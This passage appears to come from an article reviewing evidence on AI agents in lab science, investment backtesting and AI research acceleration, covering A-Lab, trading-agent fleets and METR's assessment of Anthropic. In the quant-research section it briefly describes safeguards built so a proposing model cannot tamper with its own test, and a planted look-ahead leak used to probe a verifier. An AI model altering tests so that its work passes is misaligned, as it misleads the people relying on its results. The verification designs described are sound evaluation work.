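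The readings were also fairly noisy. When a second person repeated the third-round test, the two sets of raw results agreed on whether a strand had bound to myoglobin in 90% of cases and to thrombin in 77%.

People did all the bench work, from the binding test to the sequencing, and matched the sequences to the designs before returning the counts. They kept the salt solution the same throughout, although the agents suggested changing it. The agents analyzed the data between rounds and chose the new designs, which the researchers ordered without editing individual sequences.

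People also changed the system partway through. Google's general-purpose Co-Scientist designed the first round, and a specialised harness with its own analysis tools designed the next two, so some of the improvement after the first round may come from the new harness. The second and third rounds are easier to compare because they used the same harness. However, no control group of agents designed a third round without seeing the second round's results, and the experiment didn't include a conventional optimiser for comparison. The experiment shows that agents can use laboratory data to recover from a serious mistake, but not how much faster they did so than a simpler method would have.

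### A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

The best-known dispute over a robotic laboratory was about how to interpret its measurements. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that mixes and bakes powders to make inorganic compounds. The paper reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

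A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks, and software looks for a structure that would produce that pattern. Similar structures can produce nearly the same pattern, so even a good measurement can lead to the wrong identification. Outside researchers questioned both the identifications and whether the compounds were new.

Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* about two years later. According to a summary listed under the paper's new title, *author correction an autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, experts reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. The new title omits the word "novel", which now means new to the platform that made the predictions, so the compounds may not be new to science.

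The experiment mostly held up as a test of whether a robot can make a chosen compound. The claim of discovery held up much less well, and more diffraction data could not have fixed it, because a compound's novelty depends on what other people have already made.

A-Lab has since moved on to batteries. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the lab now measures how well materials conduct ions, and that a custom AI agent interprets each result and proposes the next experiments. People still set the direction of the research and maintain the machines. According to Sisson, the lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

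That figure needs some allowance for repairs. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty supply of powder can stop the laboratory overnight, and the robots can't always restart it. A graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. Breakdowns are evidently common enough for A-Lab to have a routine for them. The number of repairs per hundred experiments would be a better measure of its independence than its speed is.

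A test of another system, AutoLabs, gives a rough idea of how far physical execution lags behind planning. R&D World reports that the robot accepted AutoLabs' instructions every time for four of five benchmark experiments, with occasional problems in the fifth, but could fully carry out only two of the five. AutoLabs ran on a single instrument in one laboratory, so the ratio may be quite different elsewhere.

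### OpenScientist: confirmed in data, untested at the bench

Many biomedical systems analyse existing data and leave the experiments to others. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, describe one of these, OpenScientist, in *Nature Medicine*, in November. A scientist sets the question, and the system searches the literature, proposes hypotheses and analyses the data. Experts judged its work in five case studies:

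| Case study | Check on the result |
|---|---|
| How well blood markers detect Alzheimer's disease | Experts judged its estimates accurate |
| Predicting survival from proteins in blood | Predictions held in a group of patients hidden from the system |
| How tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's, might affect the acidity of lysosomes, which break down cell waste | The pattern was reproducible; experiments have yet to test the mechanism |
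| Hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | Held in an outside group of patients, with a weaker signal in randomised controls |
| A comparison of protein measurements | Agreed with an independent human analysis in a blinded comparison planned in advance |

These are good checks for data analysis. The hidden patients are held-out data, so they guard against selecting a result that is only noise, and the blinded comparison is useful because neither analysis could influence the other. But none of the checks is a laboratory experiment. This hardly matters for the survival model, since a doctor who wants a prediction doesn't need to know why it works. It matters a lot for the claim about tau, which is about a cause. Testing that claim would require changing the amount of tau in cells and measuring whether their lysosomes became less acidic.

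Roberts and colleagues estimate that the system did in minutes what would take people months, but their estimate covers only the analysis. If testing the tau hypothesis in the laboratory takes two years, saving three months on the analysis shortens the whole project by about a ninth.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

A case from September 2026 shows an even wider gap between finding a pattern and knowing what it means. Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). A DNA sequence can suggest what an enzyme does, but researchers have to make and test the enzyme to find out. The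 *Science and Technology Daily* report by 张 also says that scientists still have to do this work.

CNN reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a *New York Times* article from September, reports that Anthropic says it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

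If Anthropic's account is right, the agents could have reached the same result independently, since two groups searching public DNA databases for relatives of CRISPR may well find the same thing. The Copenhagen team would then have a fair claim to have found it first, but that would not make the agents' search any less capable. The amount of human guidance matters more than who was first when judging what agents can do, because a person who tells 950 agents which enzyme family to look at has already made much of the discovery.

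Dated records from Copenhagen could establish who found the enzyme first. The instructions people gave the agents and the agents' traces would show how much of the search the agents did on their own. Laboratory tests of the enzyme can't settle either dispute.

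## Loops in investment research

A round of protein tests takes weeks, but an investment researcher can test an idea on ten years of prices in seconds. This quick test is a weak verifier, because a trading rule may look profitable on past prices only because of luck, an error in the data, or a rise in the whole market.

### From an idea to a trade

Suppose a researcher suspects that share prices react too slowly to good earnings news. The work typically goes through six stages:

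1. The researcher states the idea and a reason it might hold, such as investors needing several days to digest a company's figures.
2. They turn it into a trading signal, a daily number for each stock that is meant to predict its return. Here it could be the gap between a company's earnings and analysts' forecasts.
3. They write code that calculates the signal and converts it into orders.
4. They run a backtest, which simulates how those orders would have performed on past data.
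5. A committee reviews the evidence and decides whether to risk money on the rule.
6. The rule trades live.

An agent can run the first four stages as a closed loop, using each backtest to revise the idea. Some designers also automate the committee. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes 44 agents that forecast returns for 18 kinds of asset, build portfolios by 21 competing methods, and then criticise and vote on each other's proposals. People write the policy that sets the goals and limits. All three authors run or co-founded Altbridge, so they have a commercial interest in the approach. They present one run, from March 2026, as an illustration and not as evidence of better returns.

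### What distorts a backtest

Researchers usually summarize a backtest with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of cash divided by the standard deviation of returns. They normally state it per year. A rule that beats cash by 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. For comparison, Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, calculates a ratio of 0.85 from 2017 to 2025 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

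A small error in dates can cause look-ahead bias, which can inflate the ratio enormously. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule on US stocks in 2026. The rule was to buy a stock for a day after a headline about strong earnings or a raised outlook, and to bet against it after the opposite news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from one day's close to the next, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But companies often publish results after the market closes, so the simulation was buying at 4 p.m. on news from later that evening. When Wang used the time of publication instead and traded at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

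Language models add a form of look-ahead bias that correct dates can't remove, because a model may remember what prices did. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. This memory did not seem to help it trade, since its forecasts were no better when it saw the companies' real names than when Wang hid them. Such memories might matter more with another model or task, and Ang and colleagues accept that this bias prevents anyone from fully backtesting a system built on language models.

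In investment research, selection from noise takes the form of overfitting, which means tailoring a rule to accidents of the past data. A loop that revises its rule after every backtest overfits very easily.

Trading costs can turn a real signal into a loss. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores for headline tone had a weak but statistically significant correlation with the next day's returns. But 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed each day, so following the scores would have meant constant buying and selling. Wang calculated that a cost of 0.027% per purchase or sale would have wiped out the entire gain.

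Finally, stock markets have tended to rise, and this market drift makes almost any rule that holds stocks appear to work. Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, tested 232 simple rules on eight exchange-traded funds. Four passed the first stage. Some of the four bought after a 20-day decline and the others after a 20-day rise, so the condition can't explain their profits. The rules made money by owning the funds while prices rose. Three of them went on to the next stage, and all three failed.

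### Correcting for the number of rules tried

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014, adjusts a backtest for the size of the search behind it. The first step is to work out how good the best of *N* worthless rules would look:

*S*₀ = √*V* · [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))].

*V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the rules tried, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. The formula approximates the expected best of *N* noisy results. The second step compares the winning rule's ratio *S* with that threshold:

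DSR = Φ( (*S* − *S*₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − γ₃*S* + ¼(γ₄ − 1)*S*²) ).

Here *T* is the number of observations, such as trading days, and both ratios are per observation, not per year. γ₃ is the skewness of the returns, which describes how lopsided they are, and γ₄ is their kurtosis, which describes how often extreme values occur. Both matter for strategies such as selling options, which tend to produce many small gains and an occasional large loss. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the usual pass mark is 0.95.

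Suppose a loop tests 1,000 worthless rules on four years of data. A Sharpe ratio measured over *Y* years has a standard error of about 1/√*Y*, so the 1,000 annual ratios scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.5. This is √*V*. The bracket comes to 0.423 × 3.090 + 0.577 × 3.376, or 3.26, and the threshold is therefore

*S*₀ ≈ 0.5 × 3.26 ≈ 1.63.

The best of these useless rules typically has an annual Sharpe ratio near 1.6, almost twice SPY's from 2017 to 2025. If returns are roughly normal, a rule from this search needs a ratio of about 2.45 to pass. If a researcher had chosen one rule in advance and tested no others, 0.82 would be enough.

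The correction depends on an accurate value of *N*, the number of independent attempts, which is hard to determine. Counting every variation is too strict, because a thousand variations on one idea amount to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts. But a language model is trained on decades of financial research, so a rule it proposes may be one that somebody else found by searching the same price history. The loop's records would then show one attempt when there had really been hundreds.

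### A rule that knew tomorrow's return

Gencay, an independent researcher, built a system that records every strategy its agent tests, so the count of tested strategies is complete at least for that agent's search. The agent can assemble strategies only from approved components, none of which has access to future data. To find out whether this restriction was necessary, Gencay bypassed it and planted a rule that used the next day's return.

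The planted rule had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 on data from 2017 to 2021 and 51.5 on data from 2022 to 2025. Its deflated Sharpe ratio, which corrects for the size of the search, was a perfect 1.00. This correction tests whether luck could explain a result, and here it could not. Held-out data didn't expose the leak either, because the rule had the next day's return there too. A ratio of 35 would make any trader suspicious, but a smaller leak, such as evening headlines matched to afternoon prices, could produce a believable one. Researchers therefore have to prevent look-ahead as well as correct for the size of the search.

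With the safeguard back in place, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, proposed 100 strategies for large US stocks. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 from 2017 to 2021, while holding the stocks gave 1.15. After 102 recorded trials, the threshold was 1.21 and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, just short of a pass. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it returned 4.7% in total, compared with 40.8% for holding the stocks. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, did no better, as the Sharpe ratio of its best strategy fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

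On a set of 39 funds covering stocks, bonds, gold and currencies, Gencay's method also certified two passive portfolios over nine years of held-out data. It rejected Gencay's own trading system, which lost 13% on gold over nine years in which the metal returned 257%.

The rejections are weaker evidence when the test period is short. In five shorter searches with GPT-4.1, every winning strategy made between 26% and 33% from 2022 to 2025, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, and none passed the correction. Holding the stocks had a ratio of 0.60 over the same four years, which is also too low to distinguish from zero in that time. The strategies may therefore have had some merit, and Gencay can conclude only that they earned less than holding the stocks.

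### A holdout that opens once

Autoresearch keeps any change that improves its score, which in trading would mean collecting lucky rules. Zhang's system, Autonomous Quant Researcher, gives the model much less control. It runs as follows:

1. The model proposes a hypothesis by filling in a form with a fixed vocabulary, for example a time of day, a condition on earlier price moves and a type of options trade. It does not write code, so it can't tamper with the test.
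2. Fixed software rejects invalid proposals and near-copies of earlier ones. A budget of 50 trials therefore buys 50 distinct ideas.
3. The software tests each idea on the discovery data, the oldest part of the history.
4. At most three of the ideas that pass go on to the validation data, which come from a later period.
5. A survivor can face the holdout, the most recent data, once. The software writes a permanent receipt before opening the file, so even a crash uses up the attempt.

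At each stage a rule has to pass every test. Among other requirements, it must make money after costs, still make money if costs are higher, and have enough trades. Zhang fixes the tests before the first result, and a tamper-evident log records every failure.

One rule shows why the last stage is there. It traded same-day options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index. On Mondays and Tuesdays it sold protection against a fall in the fund and limited its possible loss by buying cheaper protection against a larger fall. The "width" in the table is the distance between the two price levels at which the protection starts.

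| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | February to August 2026 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Average profit per trade, after costs | 5.69% of width | 4.82% of width | 0.52% of width |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

The rule passed eight of the nine holdout tests. It made money overall, even with doubled costs, but it lost money in one half of the period, so the software rejected it. A loop that stopped at validation would have accepted a rule with a Sharpe ratio above 3. The rule came from the model's thirteenth run, and if earlier runs had used the same validation months, those months were no longer a fresh test.

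Six months is too short to show that the rule is worthless. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so the true value could easily be 1. It is unlikely to be 3, because a rule with a true ratio of 3 would score 0.26 or less over six months only about 3% of the time.

Roughly two dozen sets of tests, covering options, funds, cryptocurrency and company earnings, produced two findings that held up. The first was that stocks with a larger share of trading away from public exchanges tended to do worse over the next 1, 5 and 20 days. This held in every year from 2021 to 2026, with *t*-statistics between −3.1 and −5.8, which would be hard to get by chance even after a fair number of attempts. The second was that the day's biggest losers tended to recover after market-wide crashes. It is less convincing because Zhang had set out to test the opposite idea,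 that unusual price moves continue. Zhang presents both as research findings, not trading strategies.

The safeguards also missed flaws. One options strategy passed every validation test, but 56% of its profit came from the market's rise. Of 138 hypotheses about bitcoin betting markets, only one passed, and it used trading volume from the same period it was predicting. Zhang sensibly added a rule after each failure, but this means the earlier results were tested less strictly than the later ones.

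In *Hard to Fool*, one independent author reports on a system he designed. The code is public, but readers have to ask him for the full records. The standard set-up uses a small model with 7 billion parameters to propose ideas, so its low success rate is weak evidence of what a leading model would find.

### From a research report to a tested signal

Stronger models seem able to find signals that last, at least before costs. In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, Zhang, Yang and Meng (2026) gave four models seven reports by Chinese stockbrokers, each describing a way to pick stocks. An agent had to turn each report into code that scored every stock every day, then improve on it over seven rounds using backtests on data from 2022 and 2023. A fixed rule then chose a set of signals from everything the agent had tried, and a program tested the set on data from 2024 and 2025.

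The program first removed the part of each return that common styles could explain, such as favouring small companies or recent winners. It then calculated the Sharpe ratio of the better-ranked half of stocks relative to the average. A ratio below 2 scored zero, and a ratio of 6 or more scored 100.

| Model | Using only the first round | After all seven rounds | Reports passed |
|---|---|---|---|
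| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.0 | 74.7 | 7 of 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 17.0 | 56.6 | 5 of 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.1 | 35.8 | 4 of 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.5 | 26.2 | 3 of 7 |

On the 2022–2023 data, the signals the four models chose performed about equally well, with average Sharpe ratios between 3.7 and 3.9. Differences between the models appeared only in the later data, so a firm that compared these agents by their backtests could not have known which one to use.

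The better models tried more varied ideas and ran more informative experiments. One report recommended looking for past price charts that resembled the present one. GPT-6.1 Sol removed parts of the method one at a time, found that some made no difference, and rejected the report's explanation. It then switched to signals based on trading within the day and scored 82.1. DeepSeek mostly adjusted the settings of the original idea, and none of its 123 candidates was good enough to enter the final test. The agents in the shadow evaluations were also weak at designing informative experiments.

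Each model attempted each report only once, and the models may have read about the market of 2024 and 2025 during training. The scoring also ignores trading costs, which could matter a great deal, judging by a similar benchmark that includes them.

In Qian, Jiang and colleagues' *Quant-Arena* (2026), nine models developed strategies for Chinese stocks using data from 2022 and 2023. A simulated account then bought the 75 top-ranked stocks in 2024 and paid realistic costs. Of 38 combinations of model and reasoning setting, only GPT-6 Sol at medium effort beat the market, returning 18.4% against 17.1%. With 38 attempts, one narrow win could easily be luck. The highest-scoring run, by GPT-6 Astra, returned only 10.7% and led mainly because it held cash on 75% of trading days.

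Costs were only one of the problems in Quant-Arena. Most models ranked stocks somewhat better than chance overall, but the stocks at the top of their lists, which the account bought, often did worse than those just below. The market figure also had no costs deducted, and most strategies kept more than half their money in cash that earned nothing. The two benchmarks used different models and search budgets, so the contrast between them doesn't measure the effect of costs alone. It still suggests that a real signal can fail to make an investor money.

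A short test period can also make results look better than they are. *EVOQUANTLAB* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports annualized returns of 18.34% on Chinese stocks and 21.30% on US stocks for its own system, using Claude Opus 5. The actual returns were 5.31% and 6.17% over about three and a half months. The system's information ratio (a Sharpe ratio measured against a benchmark) was about 1.6 in both markets, which is less than one standard error above zero over so short a period. The paper's hourly cryptocurrency test is more useful as a warning, because a rival agent made the predictions that correlated best with later returns and still lost money when it traded on them.

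### Agents that choose the trades themselves

Some agents skip the research and just decide what to buy. To test whether they have any skill, Wang ran six models 91 times in total over three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Every five trading days, the agent received prices, indicators and recent headlines for 56 large US companies and could place orders.

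Wang split each run's returns into two parts with a regression:

return above cash = α + β₁(market) + β₂(size) + β₃(growth) + β₄(momentum) + error.

The β terms measure how much the portfolio moved with the market as a whole and with three common styles of investing. An investor can get those returns from an inexpensive fund. Alpha (α) is the remaining return, the part that might reflect skill at picking stocks.

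No run had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was a loss of 2.3% a year, and the 95% interval ran from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 0.1%. When Wang replaced each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same industry, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. The agents favoured stocks with good news, but two of the models earned about as much with no headlines or with headlines about the wrong company. In 2020 the agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

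A single run would have needed an alpha of around 14% a year to be significant, so the individual results can't rule out a useful edge. The average over all runs is better evidence, and it makes a useful edge unlikely. But the models were small or mid-sized, and undervalued stocks are probably hardest to find among large US companies. Luck also made rankings unreliable. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

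The agents were much better at following instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash when markets were uncertain or falling, the share it held in stocks fell by 30 percentage points.

### Two fleets in production

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) give the largest public record of such agents at work. They operated both systems they describe. The record covers 90 days of trading over about six months, with a gap in the middle.

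| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2026) | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500–599, about 100 active at a time |
| Main model | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.7-Plus |
| Traded | 12 joke cryptocurrencies | About 100 contracts that track asset prices |
| Money | Real | Mostly simulated, at live prices |
| Result | 16.2% of accounts made a profit | 15% of accounts made a profit in the final week |

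On DX Terminal Pro, the median account ended with about half its starting value. Each trade cost 2.3%, which would have made most strategies lose money. Fees explain much less of the losses on DXAP, where agents lost $217,000 by late July and would still have lost $148,000 without fees. In one week, 15% of the DXAP agents were ahead, compared with 53% of a group of human traders. That group came from a leaderboard, which may have favoured successful traders, but the simulation also made the agents' results look better by leaving out some of the costs of real trading.

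The harness influenced the agents' behaviour in unintended ways. DXAP showed each agent the three assets that had risen most. Agents picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list, although the two were otherwise similar. They typically borrowed to take positions five times the size of their stake, regardless of how volatile the asset was. Asking agents to calculate how far the price could move before they lost their stake did not make them more careful. Adding automatic orders to sell after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result by 0.39% per position, but the fleet would still have lost money.

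A better model might not have helped them. In June, Barton and colleagues replayed 416 saved situations with three leading models, including Claude Fable 5, and could not tell which made better decisions. Fable 5 was more consistent than the two Qwen models when given the same situation again, but cost about 25 times as much to run as Qwen3.7-Plus. The replay covered only seven days of market data, too short a period to show any advantage that takes weeks to appear.

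Barton and colleagues have an interest in their product's success, so their report of its losses is more believable. They also retracted three earlier claims of success. In one check, agents with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart, so any smaller difference between two designs could be due to chance. Even starting the same agent 15 minutes earlier or later could turn a small profit into a loss.

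### What investment firms report

Large investment firms have better data and more experienced researchers than either fleet, but they publish much less. Man Group, a British investment manager, has built a system called AlphaGPT that proposes signals, writes the code and runs the backtests. A human committee then decides which signals the firm may trade on. Approval means a signal has met the firm's own standards, a more demanding check than a backtest alone. Outsiders can't tell from it how much the signal later earned or how many proposals the committee turned down.

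Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, lets a system from its AIA Labs division make investment decisions. *Bridgewater* (2026), a November article on the German site finanzen.net, reports that the AI manages $4.5 billion and has beaten the market, but not the firm's own fund managers. Because the system invested real money, the result avoids look-ahead bias. But a fund can also beat the market by taking more risk, or through the kind of style exposure that explained most of the returns in Wang's runs. Distinguishing skill from exposure requires the fund's returns over time and its holdings.

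The comparison with the human managers is just as hard to interpret. The humans had a very good year. Bridgewater's main fund, Pure Alpha, gained 18.4% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026), which cites a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. If two equally skilled managers each have returns with a standard deviation of 12% a year, and the correlation between their returns is 0.5, one will still finish more than eight percentage points ahead of the other in about half of all years.

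### Why a live record takes so long

Live trading is the strongest check in this field because no model can remember the future, but it is also the slowest. The *t*-statistic of a live record is roughly the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. A common standard for significance is a *t*-statistic of 2, which gives the following waiting times:

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years for a 50% chance of reaching *t* = 2 | Years for an 80% chance |
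|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |

A fund with a true ratio of 0.6, a respectable result, needs about 11 years for an even chance of showing that its returns aren't luck. Firms that trade thousands of times a day can do this in months, since each day contains many separate bets. But more trades don't help if they all depend on the same market move. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, so they counted days instead of positions.

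AI funds face a further difficulty because the models behind them change every few months. After ten years, a firm that upgrades each time will have returns from perhaps 30 different systems, and the early returns may be weak evidence about the current one. If the firm keeps the old model to make its record consistent, it will eventually have good evidence about a system that nobody would still choose to use. An investor deciding today therefore has to rely mostly on backtests and on how carefully the firm ran them, including how many rules it tried before finding the one it is selling.

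## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies can quickly learn how useful their agents are because their own researchers use them all day, and the companies can log that use. The logs cover real work instead of test questions. But outsiders rarely get the raw data, and each company chooses what to publish.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR had scores for models that Anthropic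 had not released, but did not ask to try those models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They added that they would not be surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. "Twice as fast" means that new models gain points on this scale at twice the earlier rate, not that they are twice as good. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post that redraws METR's graph, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend was about 15.

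| Analysis | Recent rate, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's version, with a one-off jump when the larger Mythos models arrive | 1.63 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or method. METR thought most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

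Every row of the table depends largely on well-specified tasks, because those are the tasks benchmarks can score. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work. Anthropic could double its rate of progress on this index without its models getting any better at choosing a research question.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

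METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes an earlier statement from Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's biggest advances. Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research rather than AI. That model was built with older, weaker assistants, so the statement doesn't contradict METR's estimate for October. But in both cases the best evidence is confidential.

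*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts on LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic's acceleration might instead be a one-time gain that OpenAI got a year earlier from using reinforcement learning to train models to reason before answering. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast when it introduced these reasoning models in 2024, and coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. This explanation fits the public scores well, and it would explain why adding other developers' models lowers the estimate. It doesn't explain METR's view that AI's contribution had become dominant by October 2026, but readers can't examine the grounds for that view.

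Hiring is another candidate. By dprkay's count, 2 of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes named it as one of the biggest factors.

In informal Slack polls, staff also estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

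A figure that large may still be compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3, since AI may deserve only part of the credit.
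2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

The result is close to the staff's 12 but only weakly confirms it. Squaring magnifies small changes in the first step, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. If the true acceleration is 1.4, or if AI caused only half of the acceleration, the researchers' speed-up could be far smaller.

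### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

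METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. These safeguards help against dishonest reporting, but other researchers would need to see the evidence to catch honest mistakes in how METR interpreted it.

The August risk report shows why outside access helped. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said they might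 already have crossed the threshold. An amended securities filing of November 10 states that Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what the company expects from future models rather than what it has observed.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has published more about individual tasks. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) measures research activity, inputs (such as agent use and how researchers spend their time) and outputs (such as code, experiments and the ECI scores of OpenAI's models). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

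Whether a program can check the answer doesn't by itself explain the gap between those two kinds of task. Agents usually failed at inference code, even though engineers can test it for speed and correct output. A test makes a failure easier to find, but the agent also has to understand a large system well enough to fix it.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026), explains how the company scored tasks. An AI classifier read records of researchers' sessions with agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out could make success rates look better or worse than they are, and it probably removes many open-ended tasks, which are the hardest to judge.

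People still had to help complete many of the longer tasks. Over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. An intervention could be a brief correction or a change of plan, so the figure is a poor measure of how much work people did.

The September post also sorted agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to reporting results. High-level planning was a very small share. Counting words understates planning, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. OpenAI says its staff set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In November, the company still described humans as "central to AI development".

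Research activity at OpenAI has grown quickly. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, and the number of experiments per active researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown, and that these counts may rise faster than research progress.

### Naam's comparison, and Google's figures

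Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon gives comparable data on work inside Google. Naam compares both companies' figures with benchmark-based horizons, using an 80% success rate. To get those horizons, Naam converts each model's ECI score into its expected horizon on METR's tests.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon on internal work, as implied by Naam's ratios | About 12 minutes | About 9 minutes |
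| Benchmark-based horizon for the same models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |
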